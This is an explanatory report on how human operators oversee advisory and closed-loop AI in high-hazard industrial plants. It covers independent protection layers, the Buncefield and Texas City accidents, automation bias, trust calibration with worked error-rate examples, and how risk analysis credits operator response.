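# Human oversight of AI in high-hazard industrial plants, and the calibrated trust it depends on

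## AI in a hazardous plant and the people who watch it

A high-hazard plant is an industrial site where loss of control can kill people or release dangerous material, such as a nuclear reactor, an oil refinery or a chemical works. For decades, automatic equipment has handled most moment-to-moment control in these plants while operators supervise from a control room. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these plants, though the nuclear industry came to it late. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, written for an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence.

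Advisory AI informs or recommends, and a person carries out the action. Closed-loop AI changes the process itself while people supervise. In both cases, the company usually names a person as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes. That person's job, human oversight, is to monitor, check, approve, override or stop the AI's outputs or actions. How much the job matters depends a good deal on which other defences in the plant could keep a mistake from causing an accident, so the report covers those first.

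### The layers around one vessel

In a hazardous plant, a pump might feed flammable liquid into a closed vessel, with an outlet valve that lets the liquid flow on to the next stage. If the level rose too high, liquid would enter pipework meant for vapour, the pressure would climb, and the contents could escape and ignite.

During normal operation, an automatic controller maintains the level. It compares a sensor reading with a target and opens or closes the outlet valve to reduce the difference. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes this as control within normal operating limits.

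If the level passes a first mark anyway, an alarm sounds, and an operator has to work out why and respond, perhaps by stopping the pump. This is the only layer that depends on human judgment. HSE does not normally count an alarm as safety equipment, since its role is to reduce how often the layers behind it have to act. But when a company relies on the operator's response to keep the risk tolerable, the operator becomes part of the safety system, and risk analysts estimate how often people fail to respond correctly.

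At a higher mark, a safety instrumented system, which is separate automatic equipment with its own sensor, cuts the feed without waiting for an operator. The last safeguard is the relief valve, a mechanical device that opens under pressure. It protects the vessel, though not necessarily the people nearby. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, a crew overfilled a tower during startup, and three relief valves opened and sent flammable liquid to a stack open to the air. The fires and explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower had no automatic safety device against overfilling, and its display showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet.

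Multiple safeguards give their full protection only if they fail separately. Engineers call a safeguard an independent protection layer only if it can stop an accident by itself and does not share a failure with the cause or with the other safeguards. The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, seemed to have several such layers. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank there with petrol. The tank had a level gauge displayed in the control room, three alarms set at rising levels and, above those, an independent switch that should have closed the inlet valves. All three alarms depended on the one gauge. When the gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning, the alarms could not sound however high the petrol rose, and the staff habitually relied on alarms. The independent switch also failed. The COMAH Competent Authority's official account, *Buncefield*, attributes this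 to a missing padlock, which should have held the switch's test lever in its working position. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and within half an hour an explosion injured more than 40 people.

The staff had two and a half hours to notice that the level on their screen had stopped moving while the tank was still filling. An AI adviser using data from the same gauge would have had the same blind spot, and a person checking its advice against that screen would not have helped.

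People can also remove layers of protection. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a site where staff had put the pressure control in manual, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves. They justified this by saying that the material tended to solidify when it stopped moving.

### Where AI enters

Bye classifies uses of AI by their relation to the control loop, which he defines as everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including operators. He was responding to *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 conference whose premises included that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye instead argues for setting the boundaries according to risk first, then deciding what requirements the technology must meet within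 each. His classification is useful, though the paper is an argument and reports no trials of its own.

The AI closest to the process is a controller with one small job. Bye cites an example that a speaker described at the 2024 conference, a machine-learning agent (a program that learns its behaviour through training) that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry where a conventional controller would not do. The agent could move only the outlet valve, and once trained, it worked perfectly. Bye suggests that such narrow limits might make an agent like this acceptable in a nuclear plant. Because it has few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for exactly its intended use, and the safety system still protects the plant if it fails. Closed-loop AI is already used outside the laboratory. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports on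 one system that runs a distillation column in Japan. Its developers first trained it on a simulator, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

Bye does not think the field of safety instrumented systems is ready for AI, and notes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical of even ordinary digital equipment in them. He allows that AI might work in parallel with a conventional system, provided the safety claim is based on the conventional one.

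Many of the proposed uses of AI around the operators are advisory. A disturbance can set off an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, and AI could pick out the ones that matter. Bye observes that operators often read alarms as a pattern that gives them an overview of the plant. A good filter would make that pattern clearer, but if a bad one held back an alarm that the operator needed, the operator would have no easy way to notice that it was missing.

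Diagnosis is harder. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might suggest why the level in the vessel is rising. Bye asks whether it should offer possible causes to explore or present a final diagnosis. The choice changes the operator's work, because an operator given possible causes checks the instruments, while one given a final diagnosis mostly just accepts or rejects it. He adds that AI engineers may be content with 94% accuracy, but nuclear process control needs failure rates closer to one in a million.

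AI can also support procedures, the written instructions that a crew follows step by step. Some systems would only guide the crew, while others would carry out steps themselves, which makes them closed-loop AI. In the most extreme arrangement Bye describes, the AI bypasses the control room and runs the plant, and operators can at most interrupt it. He thinks whether this is tolerable depends on the worst case. It might be tolerable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or an underground plant in a remote place, but he expects that normal industrial plants will still require some human oversight.

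Maintenance and document work are outside the loop. Engineers use machine learning to judge the condition of equipment, and language models to search and sort reports of past events. An engineer who doubts a prediction about a pump can take another measurement and ask a colleague, while an operator facing a rising level may not have time to do either. Bye therefore expects oversight to be easier offline, but he doesn't treat offline work as harmless, because poor maintenance can leave a hidden fault for operators to discover later. If somebody connects the document-search tool to the control room so that it advises operators live, it becomes part of the loop and needs to be scrutinized accordingly.

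Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects reactors to have automatic protection against fast faults, so that no human needs to act for about 30 minutes (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). After that, the operator must still have enough time to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and complete it. ONR accepts that operators of simpler facilities may argue for a different figure. By the reactor standard, a closed-loop AI that could do serious harm in five minutes needs an automatic safeguard to back it up, however attentive the crew.

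### What the overseer has to do

"Oversight" covers several tasks, and a person well equipped for one may be helpless at another.

| Task | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | State of the plant; what the AI is doing and within what limits | Sustained attention through long quiet spells | Knowing what correct behaviour looks like | To question and to call for help |
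| Checking advice | Evidence that does not come from the AI | Enough to look before acting | Diagnosis | To reject the advice |
| Approving an action | The proposed action, the reason for it and its likely effect | A delay that the process can tolerate | Predicting how the plant will respond | To refuse or postpone |
| Overriding | A clear sign that the current action is wrong | Less than the time to damage | Quick recognition | To stop the AI without asking first |
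| Taking over manually | Present state, recent trend, and which controls are now in human hands | Enough to build a picture and then act | Practised control by hand | Command that the whole crew recognises |
| Reviewing afterwards | Records of what the AI received and did, and of what people did | Hours or days | Analysis of both plant and software | To change the system or withdraw it |

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reduces much of human oversight to two conditions: enough knowledge to understand the system's operations, and the power to intervene. Companies can easily provide one without the other. An operator with an "approve" button but no independent reading has the power to intervene but lacks the knowledge. An operator who sees the error but must phone a manager has the knowledge but can't act on it. Bye makes the same complaint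 about the word "oversight" when he asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?"

The twelve articles that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed deal largely with vehicles, ships and robots, so their figures apply only loosely to plants. One figure that is still useful is that drivers of automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from a side task before they take control. Those drivers can look up and see the road, whereas a plant operator has to infer conditions inside a vessel from instruments.

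Operators rely heavily on the display. In *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), ONR asks that the interface show the behaviour and status of automatic control, give early warning, support diagnosis and let the operator overcome failures of automated safety systems. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two psychologists who work for the US nuclear regulator, argue in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* that operators of new reactor designs will depend on the display even more, because they will lose cues such as vibration and sound. They also warn that an unclear division of authority can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions at the critical moment.

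### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation itself may leave people badly prepared for the tasks they still have to do. She began with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automated parts and take control when they fail.

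Operators who take over from automation need manual skills that they no longer practise because the automation does the work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one sends it swinging around the target. This skill fades with disuse, as does knowledge of how the plant behaves, so a veteran who has only monitored for years may have become a beginner again. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Those who controlled by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry lacks that knowledge, and probably faces a process that needs more skill than usual because something is wrong with it.

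Monitoring also requires skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the argument that an untrained monitor would not know what to look for. Bainbridge argued from vigilance experiments that even a skilled and motivated monitor cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.

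Automatic control can also hide a growing fault. Suppose the vessel's outlet pipe slowly clogs. The controller opens the valve a little wider each hour, which keeps the level on target until the valve is fully open. The level then starts to climb, so the operator gets the first obvious sign of trouble only when the controller can no longer compensate.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it decides well. Bainbridge called this task impossible. In real time the person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and human judgement is a poor standard for that if it was inadequate to begin with. If people must check the details, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Much current AI does not meet that condition. Bye treats its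 inner workings as a black box and thinks people might at most get an account of the reasons behind a conclusion.

Bainbridge's five-page paper draws on studies of process operators, pilots and laboratory volunteers. It does not measure how often plant crews miss a failure, and its argument applies more strongly to some plants than to others. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically, which removes most of the take-over problem. The problem is worst where shutdown is complex or costly and the crew has to keep the process stable instead. It also grows as intervention becomes rarer, because operators get less practice, so the plants that least often need intervention may need to spend the most on training.

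Nobody has a settled way to keep operators alert. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, a language model that gives good and bad advice in random order so that operators keep paying attention. Bainbridge objected to a similar idea in 1983, arguing that operators will not trust a computer that fails more often on purpose. Operators who trust a sound system too little won't benefit from it, but too much trust encourages automation bias, in which people let a system's output replace their own search for evidence.

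Suppose an AI in charge of the vessel misjudges the level at four in the morning. For the operator to correct the error, an instrument that does not share it has to show the true level, and the operator has to look at that instrument, believe it over the AI, and still have time to cut the feed. Naming someone on an organisation chart as responsible for oversight does not guarantee that any of this will happen.

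## What calibrated trust means and why oversight depends on it

How far operators trust the AI partly determines whether they check its output against an instrument, and which they believe when the two disagree. But people use the word "trust" loosely. Bye notes that when engineers say you can trust an AI, they often mean that it performs well. He would call that trustworthiness and keep "trust" for the user's attitude, because a user may trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right.

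Trustworthiness is how reliable a system is at a given task under given conditions, so the same AI can be trustworthy at spotting a worn pump but not a faulty sensor. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output, whether they follow it, check it or reject it. Trust affects plant safety only by changing what operators do.

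### What trust rests on

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sets out an account of trust that researchers still use. It borrows a chain from social psychology, in which a person's beliefs about a system shape their attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action, so either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may also rely on a system without trusting it, as when they follow a filter they dislike during an alarm flood because nobody could read the full list.

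Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the present situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. An operator might know that a diagnostic AI has been right all year (performance), that it compares current readings with past faults (process), and that its developers meant it for steady running (purpose). The last two would be reasons for the operator to be careful during startup, however good the record was.

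Lee and See say that trust resting on only one of these can be fragile, though the studies they cite for this claim are about trust between people. Operators who can't see how an AI works may have little besides its record to go on. A long run of good advice could then raise their trust too far, and one conspicuous failure could destroy it.

In Lee and See's model, calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. An operator's trust can match an AI's average reliability and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose an AI gives correct diagnoses 98% of the time in steady running and 60% of the time during startup, and an operator always treats it as about 90% reliable. That operator trusts it too little on most days and far too much during startup, when mistakes are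 most likely.

Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If resolution is poor, a software update could make the AI much worse and the operator's trust would hardly change. They also add specificity, which has two forms. Functional specificity means trusting the AI's pump diagnoses more than its sensor diagnoses if they are more reliable, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust from moment to moment as conditions change. Calibrated trust in the full sense needs all of these, because it has to keep matching the AI's trustworthiness over time.

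### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 the psychologist Parasuraman and the Honeywell researcher Riley named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

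False alarms commonly cause disuse. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Consider a hypothetical detector that notices 99% of leaks and sounds falsely in 1% of the hours without one. If a leak occurs in one hour out of a thousand, the detector will sound about eleven times in a thousand hours, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it has understood its record correctly. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "automation abuse" for the practice Bainbridge had complained of, in which the operator is left with whatever tasks remain.

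Automation bias is one form of misuse. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), a review for nuclear safety analysts, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, divides it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the system did not flag anything. An example would be an operator who misses the rising level in the vessel from the previous section because the AI watching it gives no warning. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. An example would be an operator who closes the outlet valve on the AI's recommendation while a second gauge shows the vessel filling.

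Professionals can follow faulty automation even when they intend not to. Stein recounts cockpit simulations in which pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did so when the alert came. In studies of medical decision aids, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing the system's advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Adding a second person may not help either. In an experiment Stein cites, teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. These findings make it hard to argue that professionals are immune to such mistakes, but pilots and doctors are not plant operators, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a control-room crew would make them.

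Complacency means monitoring automation less closely when it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This differs from the boredom of watching a quiet screen. A busy operator attends to the jobs that will go wrong without them, so the automated job gets less attention. An operator told to watch the AI more closely has to take attention away from other work.

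### How a better AI can leave almost as many errors

The effect of checking on safety is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Every figure in this example is invented. An AI makes *N* recommendations a year, and a share *p* of them are wrong. Operators check a share *c*, and a check catches a share *s* of the errors it meets. A wrong recommendation therefore has a chance of *c* × *s* of being caught, which gives:

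**uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − c × s)**

If an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 2% are wrong, it makes 20 errors. If operators check 90% of the recommendations and catch 80% of the errors in those they check, they catch 14.4 errors a year on average and miss 5.6. If they check only 30%, they miss 15.2.

Now suppose the company installs a better AI that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and operators respond by checking only 10% of its advice. The AI makes 5 errors, and 4.6 go uncaught. It makes a quarter as many errors as the old AI, but the number of uncaught errors falls by less than a fifth. If operators had kept checking 90% of the advice, only 1.4 errors would have gone uncaught.

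Operators who check recommendations also sometimes reject sound ones. If they wrongly reject a share *f* of the sound recommendations they check, they reject N × (1 − p) × c × f sound recommendations a year. The table uses an *f* of 5%.

| AI error rate | Share checked | Errors made | Errors uncaught | Sound advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20 | 5.6 | 44.1 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
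| 1% | 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5 | 1.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Halving the AI's error rate can leave the plant worse off if operators also check less. With a 1% error rate and 10% checking, 9.2 errors get through, compared with 5.6 with the original AI and more careful operators. Operators may give up checking because they reject so much good advice. In the table, at the 0.5% error rate, those who check 90% of the advice reject more than twelve sound recommendations for every bad one they stop.

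The formula assumes that operators are as likely to check wrong recommendations as right ones. Operators with good resolution and specificity would do better, because they would check more when the AI was more likely to be wrong. If they checked only 30% of all recommendations but 80% of the wrong ones, 7.2 errors would pass with the original AI instead of 15.2. They would get most of the benefit of heavy checking with a third of the effort. Operators can also check wrong recommendations less often than right ones, if the AI's errors look more plausible than its correct advice. Where the AI and the operator both rely on one faulty gauge, like the one at Buncefield, *s* is zero.

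### When checking pays, and why experience misleads

Operators should not check everything. A check takes time away from other work, and rejecting sound advice may delay an action that the plant needs. Let *K* be the cost of one check, *R* the cost of rejecting a sound recommendation and *L* the loss from an uncaught error. One more check prevents an expected loss of p × s × L. It costs K, plus the expected cost of a mistaken rejection. Checking is therefore worth its cost when:

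**p × s × L > K + (1 − p) × f × R**

In the same invented example, suppose a check costs 1 unit, a mistaken rejection 10 and an uncaught error 1,000. At a 2% error rate, a check prevents an expected loss of 16 units and costs about 1.5, including the expected cost of mistaken rejections. At 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of 4 units for about the same cost. Checking would remain worthwhile until the AI erred less than about once in 530 recommendations. If an uncaught error cost only 50 units, checking would not be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate.

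It is sensible for operators to check an AI's advice somewhat less as the AI improves, particularly when the advice can do little harm. An operator who double-checks every maintenance reminder is wasting time. The danger is that operators check less because they seldom find errors, without considering how bad the remaining errors could be. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists wrong estimates of the value of automatic and manual control among the causes of misuse and disuse.

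Consider a dangerous error that occurs in one recommendation out of 10,000 and causes a loss of 100,000 units. By the rule above, a check prevents an expected loss of 8 units, more than five times its cost. But at 1,000 recommendations a year, operators who checked every one would catch such an error about once in twelve and a half years, and would catch none in 92% of years. If five crews shared the work equally, any one crew would expect to wait more than sixty years. Judging by almost everything they experienced, the operators would wrongly conclude that checking was a waste of time.

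Operators who check an AI less often also get less evidence about whether they need to check it. If they make 100 checks a year and the AI has a 0.5% error rate, they have a 67% chance of finding no errors. If the error rate rose to 2%, they would still have a 20% chance of finding none, so a year without detected errors is weak evidence that the AI has not become four times worse. Unchecked errors may also leave no trace if the process tolerates them or another safeguard intervenes.

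Stein calls the result learned carelessness, and warns that an aid with 95% accuracy may cause its most serious failures after people have learned that they usually don't need to check it. Daily experience is therefore not enough to calibrate operators' trust when errors are rare and severe. Operators need to see such errors in training, or learn from someone who has tested the AI on many more cases than one crew will ever see. Lee and See's process and purpose also matter, because an operator who knows what an AI was built for can anticipate a failure before it first happens.

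### Measuring trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is a questionnaire that asks people how much they trust a system, often on a standard scale. But a high score means little until researchers compare it with what the system can do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI explanations, criticizes much of the research for reporting a single overall rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability.

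Attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment on people who had filled in a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with low scores. A company that selected overseers by such a questionnaire might choose the wrong ones, although one experiment does not show that complacent people make better monitors.

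Observing people's behavior avoids that problem but creates others. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people rely on AI advice. Eight recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

How often a crew agrees with an AI does not show whether its trust is calibrated. If two crews each receive 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each rejects 20, both agree with the AI 98% of the time. But one crew may have rejected exactly the 20 wrong recommendations, while the other rejected 20 sound ones and accepted every wrong one. Only the first crew's oversight would provide any protection.

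The accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 studies used, can be even more misleading when errors are rare. In the worked example, a crew that accepts everything from the original AI is right 98% of the time. The crew that checks 90% of the advice is right about 95% of the time, because it stops 14 bad recommendations but also rejects 44 sound ones. The crew that checks nothing scores higher because a missed danger and a needless refusal count as equal mistakes.

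Agreement is also a weak measure because an operator may have reached the same conclusion as the AI independently. To see whether the advice changed people's decisions, 20 of the studies had them decide first, then see the advice and decide again. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis describe this approach as more informative but still at an early stage. They also warn that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers instead of specialists. In a control room, the method might change what it measures, because an operator who must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has already done some independent thinking.

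A plant could also measure checking directly by recording whether operators opened an independent trend or called a field worker before approving an action. This comes closest to measuring *c* in the formula, but it does not measure *s*, because an operator can open a display without taking it in.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, deals with the quality of checking. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The calculation needs the share of wrong advice that a person rejects, *H*, and the share of sound advice that the person also rejects, *F*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas, in which *z* converts a percentage into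 a position on the normal curve:

**sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)**

**criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes wrong advice from sound advice. The criterion is how much evidence they need before rejecting advice. An operator who rejects 80% of wrong advice and 5% of sound advice has a sensitivity of about 2.5, as does one who rejects 60% of wrong advice and 1.3% of sound advice. The second operator is just as good at detecting errors but more reluctant to reject advice, with a criterion of about 1.0, compared with 0.4 for the first. Better instruments might do little for the second operator, who may need clearer authority to reject advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement miss this kind of shift in criterion.

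The best criterion depends on the stakes and on how often the AI errs. With the stakes assumed above, operators should reject the 2% AI's advice unless the evidence favours that advice by about two to one. They should accept the 0.5% AI's advice unless the evidence is about two to one against it. Operators should need stronger evidence to reject a more reliable AI's advice, but much weaker evidence should be enough if its errors would be a hundred times worse.

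These measures require known AI errors, and a good AI makes few errors. If a person caught all five wrong recommendations in a simulator session, the hit rate would be 100% and the sensitivity would be infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends pooling results from several tests and adding half a case to each count, which would lower this hit rate to 92%. The equipment also affects the score, so a low score may reflect a poor display. The human oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) involves checking whether the signs of an error are accessible, observable and timely before checking whether the person can detect them.

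### Is trust the wrong thing to aim for?

The formula for uncaught errors has no term for trust. A company could try to raise *c* and *s* directly, for instance by requiring an independent reading before anyone approves an action, without trying to change how operators feel about the AI. Some researchers have taken a similar approach. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, sets trust aside and defines good calibration as confidence that matches what a tool can do. It measures reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

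This seems right for routine advice that an independent instrument can confirm in the time available, but it's less convincing as a complete answer. A rule can make an operator open a second display, but an operator who considers the rule pointless may click through it, so *c* rises on paper while *s* falls sharply. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while procedural compliance alone did not protect them as well. Operators also cannot check everything during an upset, and trust will influence what they leave unchecked.

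Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, and it applies to measured reliance as much as to trust. Trust calibration suits what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes. Someone must also be able to tell whether the AI's output was correct. In large-world problems, people may not know the possible outcomes or even what they should be trying to achieve. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks an AI for directions as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was trustworthy, but the hiker needed help with a different question, perhaps whether to turn back.

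In a control room, an AI might correctly identify the fastest way to bring a level back to target when the crew should be shutting the unit down. An operator who accepted that advice would score well on every measure described above. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out what decision they face and which strategy suits it before they consider whether to accept a recommendation.

Defenders of calibration can answer this criticism well for much of plant work. Benk and Sokol trace the idea to industrial automation, where it was meant to help operators decide when to rely on their tools, and they object mainly to its spread into medicine, law enforcement and finance. Engineers can usually establish whether a pump is failing or a level is rising, at least afterwards. Defenders can also make the probabilities and consequences explicit, as the calculations above do. But Benk and Sokol are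 right that such formal treatment works only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

The reply is weakest for unfamiliar accidents. Lee and See argued that trust guides people most when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand the automation fully. Nobody can supply a value for *p* in those situations, because the AI has no record in them. A crew would then have to judge the AI by what they know of its methods and intended use, from which they may learn only that its designers never prepared it for what is happening.

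## Risk analysis: how much protection a human response is counted for

Many oil and chemical companies use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. The analysis covers only accidents that someone has imagined, because no one can estimate the probability of the others. It assigns each safeguard a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when the plant needs it. A safeguard with a probability of 0.1 fails one time in ten. The analysis also assigns a probability of failure to operators, and this is the closest thing industry has to an official estimate of how much protection human oversight provides.

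### How the calculation works

British regulators and fuel companies set out the procedure after Buncefield in the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Analysts start with one accident, such as a tank overflowing, and decide how often they could tolerate it. They list the events that could start it, such as a stuck gauge or an operator's mistake, and estimate how often each happens in a year. They multiply each frequency by the failure probability of every safeguard that could still stop the accident. They may also multiply by the chance that the vapour ignites or that somebody is nearby. Then they add up the results. If the total exceeds the tolerable frequency, the company needs better or additional safeguards.

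Suppose an AI controls the level in the vessel described earlier. The figures are illustrative. The AI causes a dangerous deviation 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to correct it one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system, which shuts off the feed automatically, fails one time in 100:

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years**

Now suppose the operator reads the level from a display that the AI produces. When the AI misjudges the level, the display is wrong too, and the operator sees no reason to act. The operator is no longer independent of the failure, so the analysts have to leave the operator out:

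**0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years**

The operator is as skilled and alert as before, but the estimated risk is ten times higher, which can decide whether a plant is acceptable. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats a catastrophic environmental release as unacceptable if it would happen more than once in 10,000 years. The vessel would just meet that limit with an independent operator, but the estimated frequency would be ten times the limit without one.

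The figure of 0.1 failures a year for the AI is close to the lowest a company could normally use. IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, does not let a company claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies this limit even if a plant's own records suggest a lower rate, unless the company has designed and run the whole system to the standard. Under the same rule, a company would still have to assume about 0.1 failures a year for an AI controller that had a flawless trial.

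### What a response must show before it counts

A company can count an operator's response as a layer of protection only if it passes certain tests; having someone on shift is not enough. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) list these tests in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*. All three are consultants who advise companies on this kind of risk analysis, and their list largely follows published industry guidelines.

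The response must be independent of whatever started the deviation and of the other safeguards. If an operator's mistake started it, the same operator gets no credit for noticing it, because the tiredness, distraction or bad instructions behind the mistake may still be present. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), an earlier paper from the same consultancy, normally extends this rule to the whole work group, including supervisors, because colleagues soon trust one another. The alarm must also come from equipment that has not failed.

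The operator must be able to stop the accident, which means detecting the problem, working out what to do and doing it. An extra alarm does not count as a layer of protection if the operator has no separate valve or pump switch to use when it sounds. The response has to suit the plant's current mode, such as startup, and somebody has to be strong enough to turn the valve by hand.

The operator must have enough time to respond. Analysts judge this from the process safety time, which is roughly how long the plant takes to get from a dangerous deviation to an accident if nobody intervenes. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish within half of that time. They also want the allowed time to exceed 5 minutes for work done entirely from the control room and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant.

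Engineers create this time by setting the alarm low enough. In one of the Process Safety Leadership Group's worked examples, a tank fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour and the company allows five minutes for the response. In that time up to 100 cubic metres flow in and raise the level by up to 20 centimetres, so the engineers set the alarm 20 centimetres below the level that triggers the automatic shutdown.

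An AI that handles alarms can use up some of that time. Suppose operators have 20 minutes, and need 1 minute to notice the alarm, 10 to diagnose the problem and 7 to close a valve. They finish with 2 minutes to spare. If an AI filter held the alarm back for 3 minutes to assess its importance, they would finish too late, and the response would no longer count as protection.

The company must also maintain the response, as it would maintain a shutdown valve. This requires a written troubleshooting guide, training for everyone who might be on shift, and regular drills with records showing that people can finish in time. Bridges and colleagues argue that a procedure and a training programme are not enough, contrary to common belief. Someone must also audit these measures, typically after the first year and every five years after that.

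Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for diagnosis in a simple process and 10 in a complex one, but they allow no credit if the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault. This exclusion matters particularly for AI, because companies often justify keeping a person in charge of an AI by pointing to human judgement in situations that nobody foresaw. Operators may well save the plant in such a situation, but analysts using this method cannot count on it.

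### Why the credit usually stops at 0.1

Analysts normally give a response that passes every test a failure probability of 0.1, and no lower. The figure covers the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together, so an excellent operator with an ordinary alarm still gets 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which guides British inspectors, treats any alarm response with a claimed failure probability below 0.1 as a safety instrumented system. The company must then design, test and manage it to the much stricter standard for such systems.

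HSE gives 0.1 as the typical failure probability for an operator in a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care. *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety* (Kosmowski, 2015), an academic review, describes the conditions for claiming a probability between the two. The alarm must be separate from the control system (unless that system is built to the safety standard), have the highest priority and be obvious to the operator. The correct response must be simple and always the same. Kosmowski recommends against claiming a probability below 0.01, even for a simple task with several alarms.

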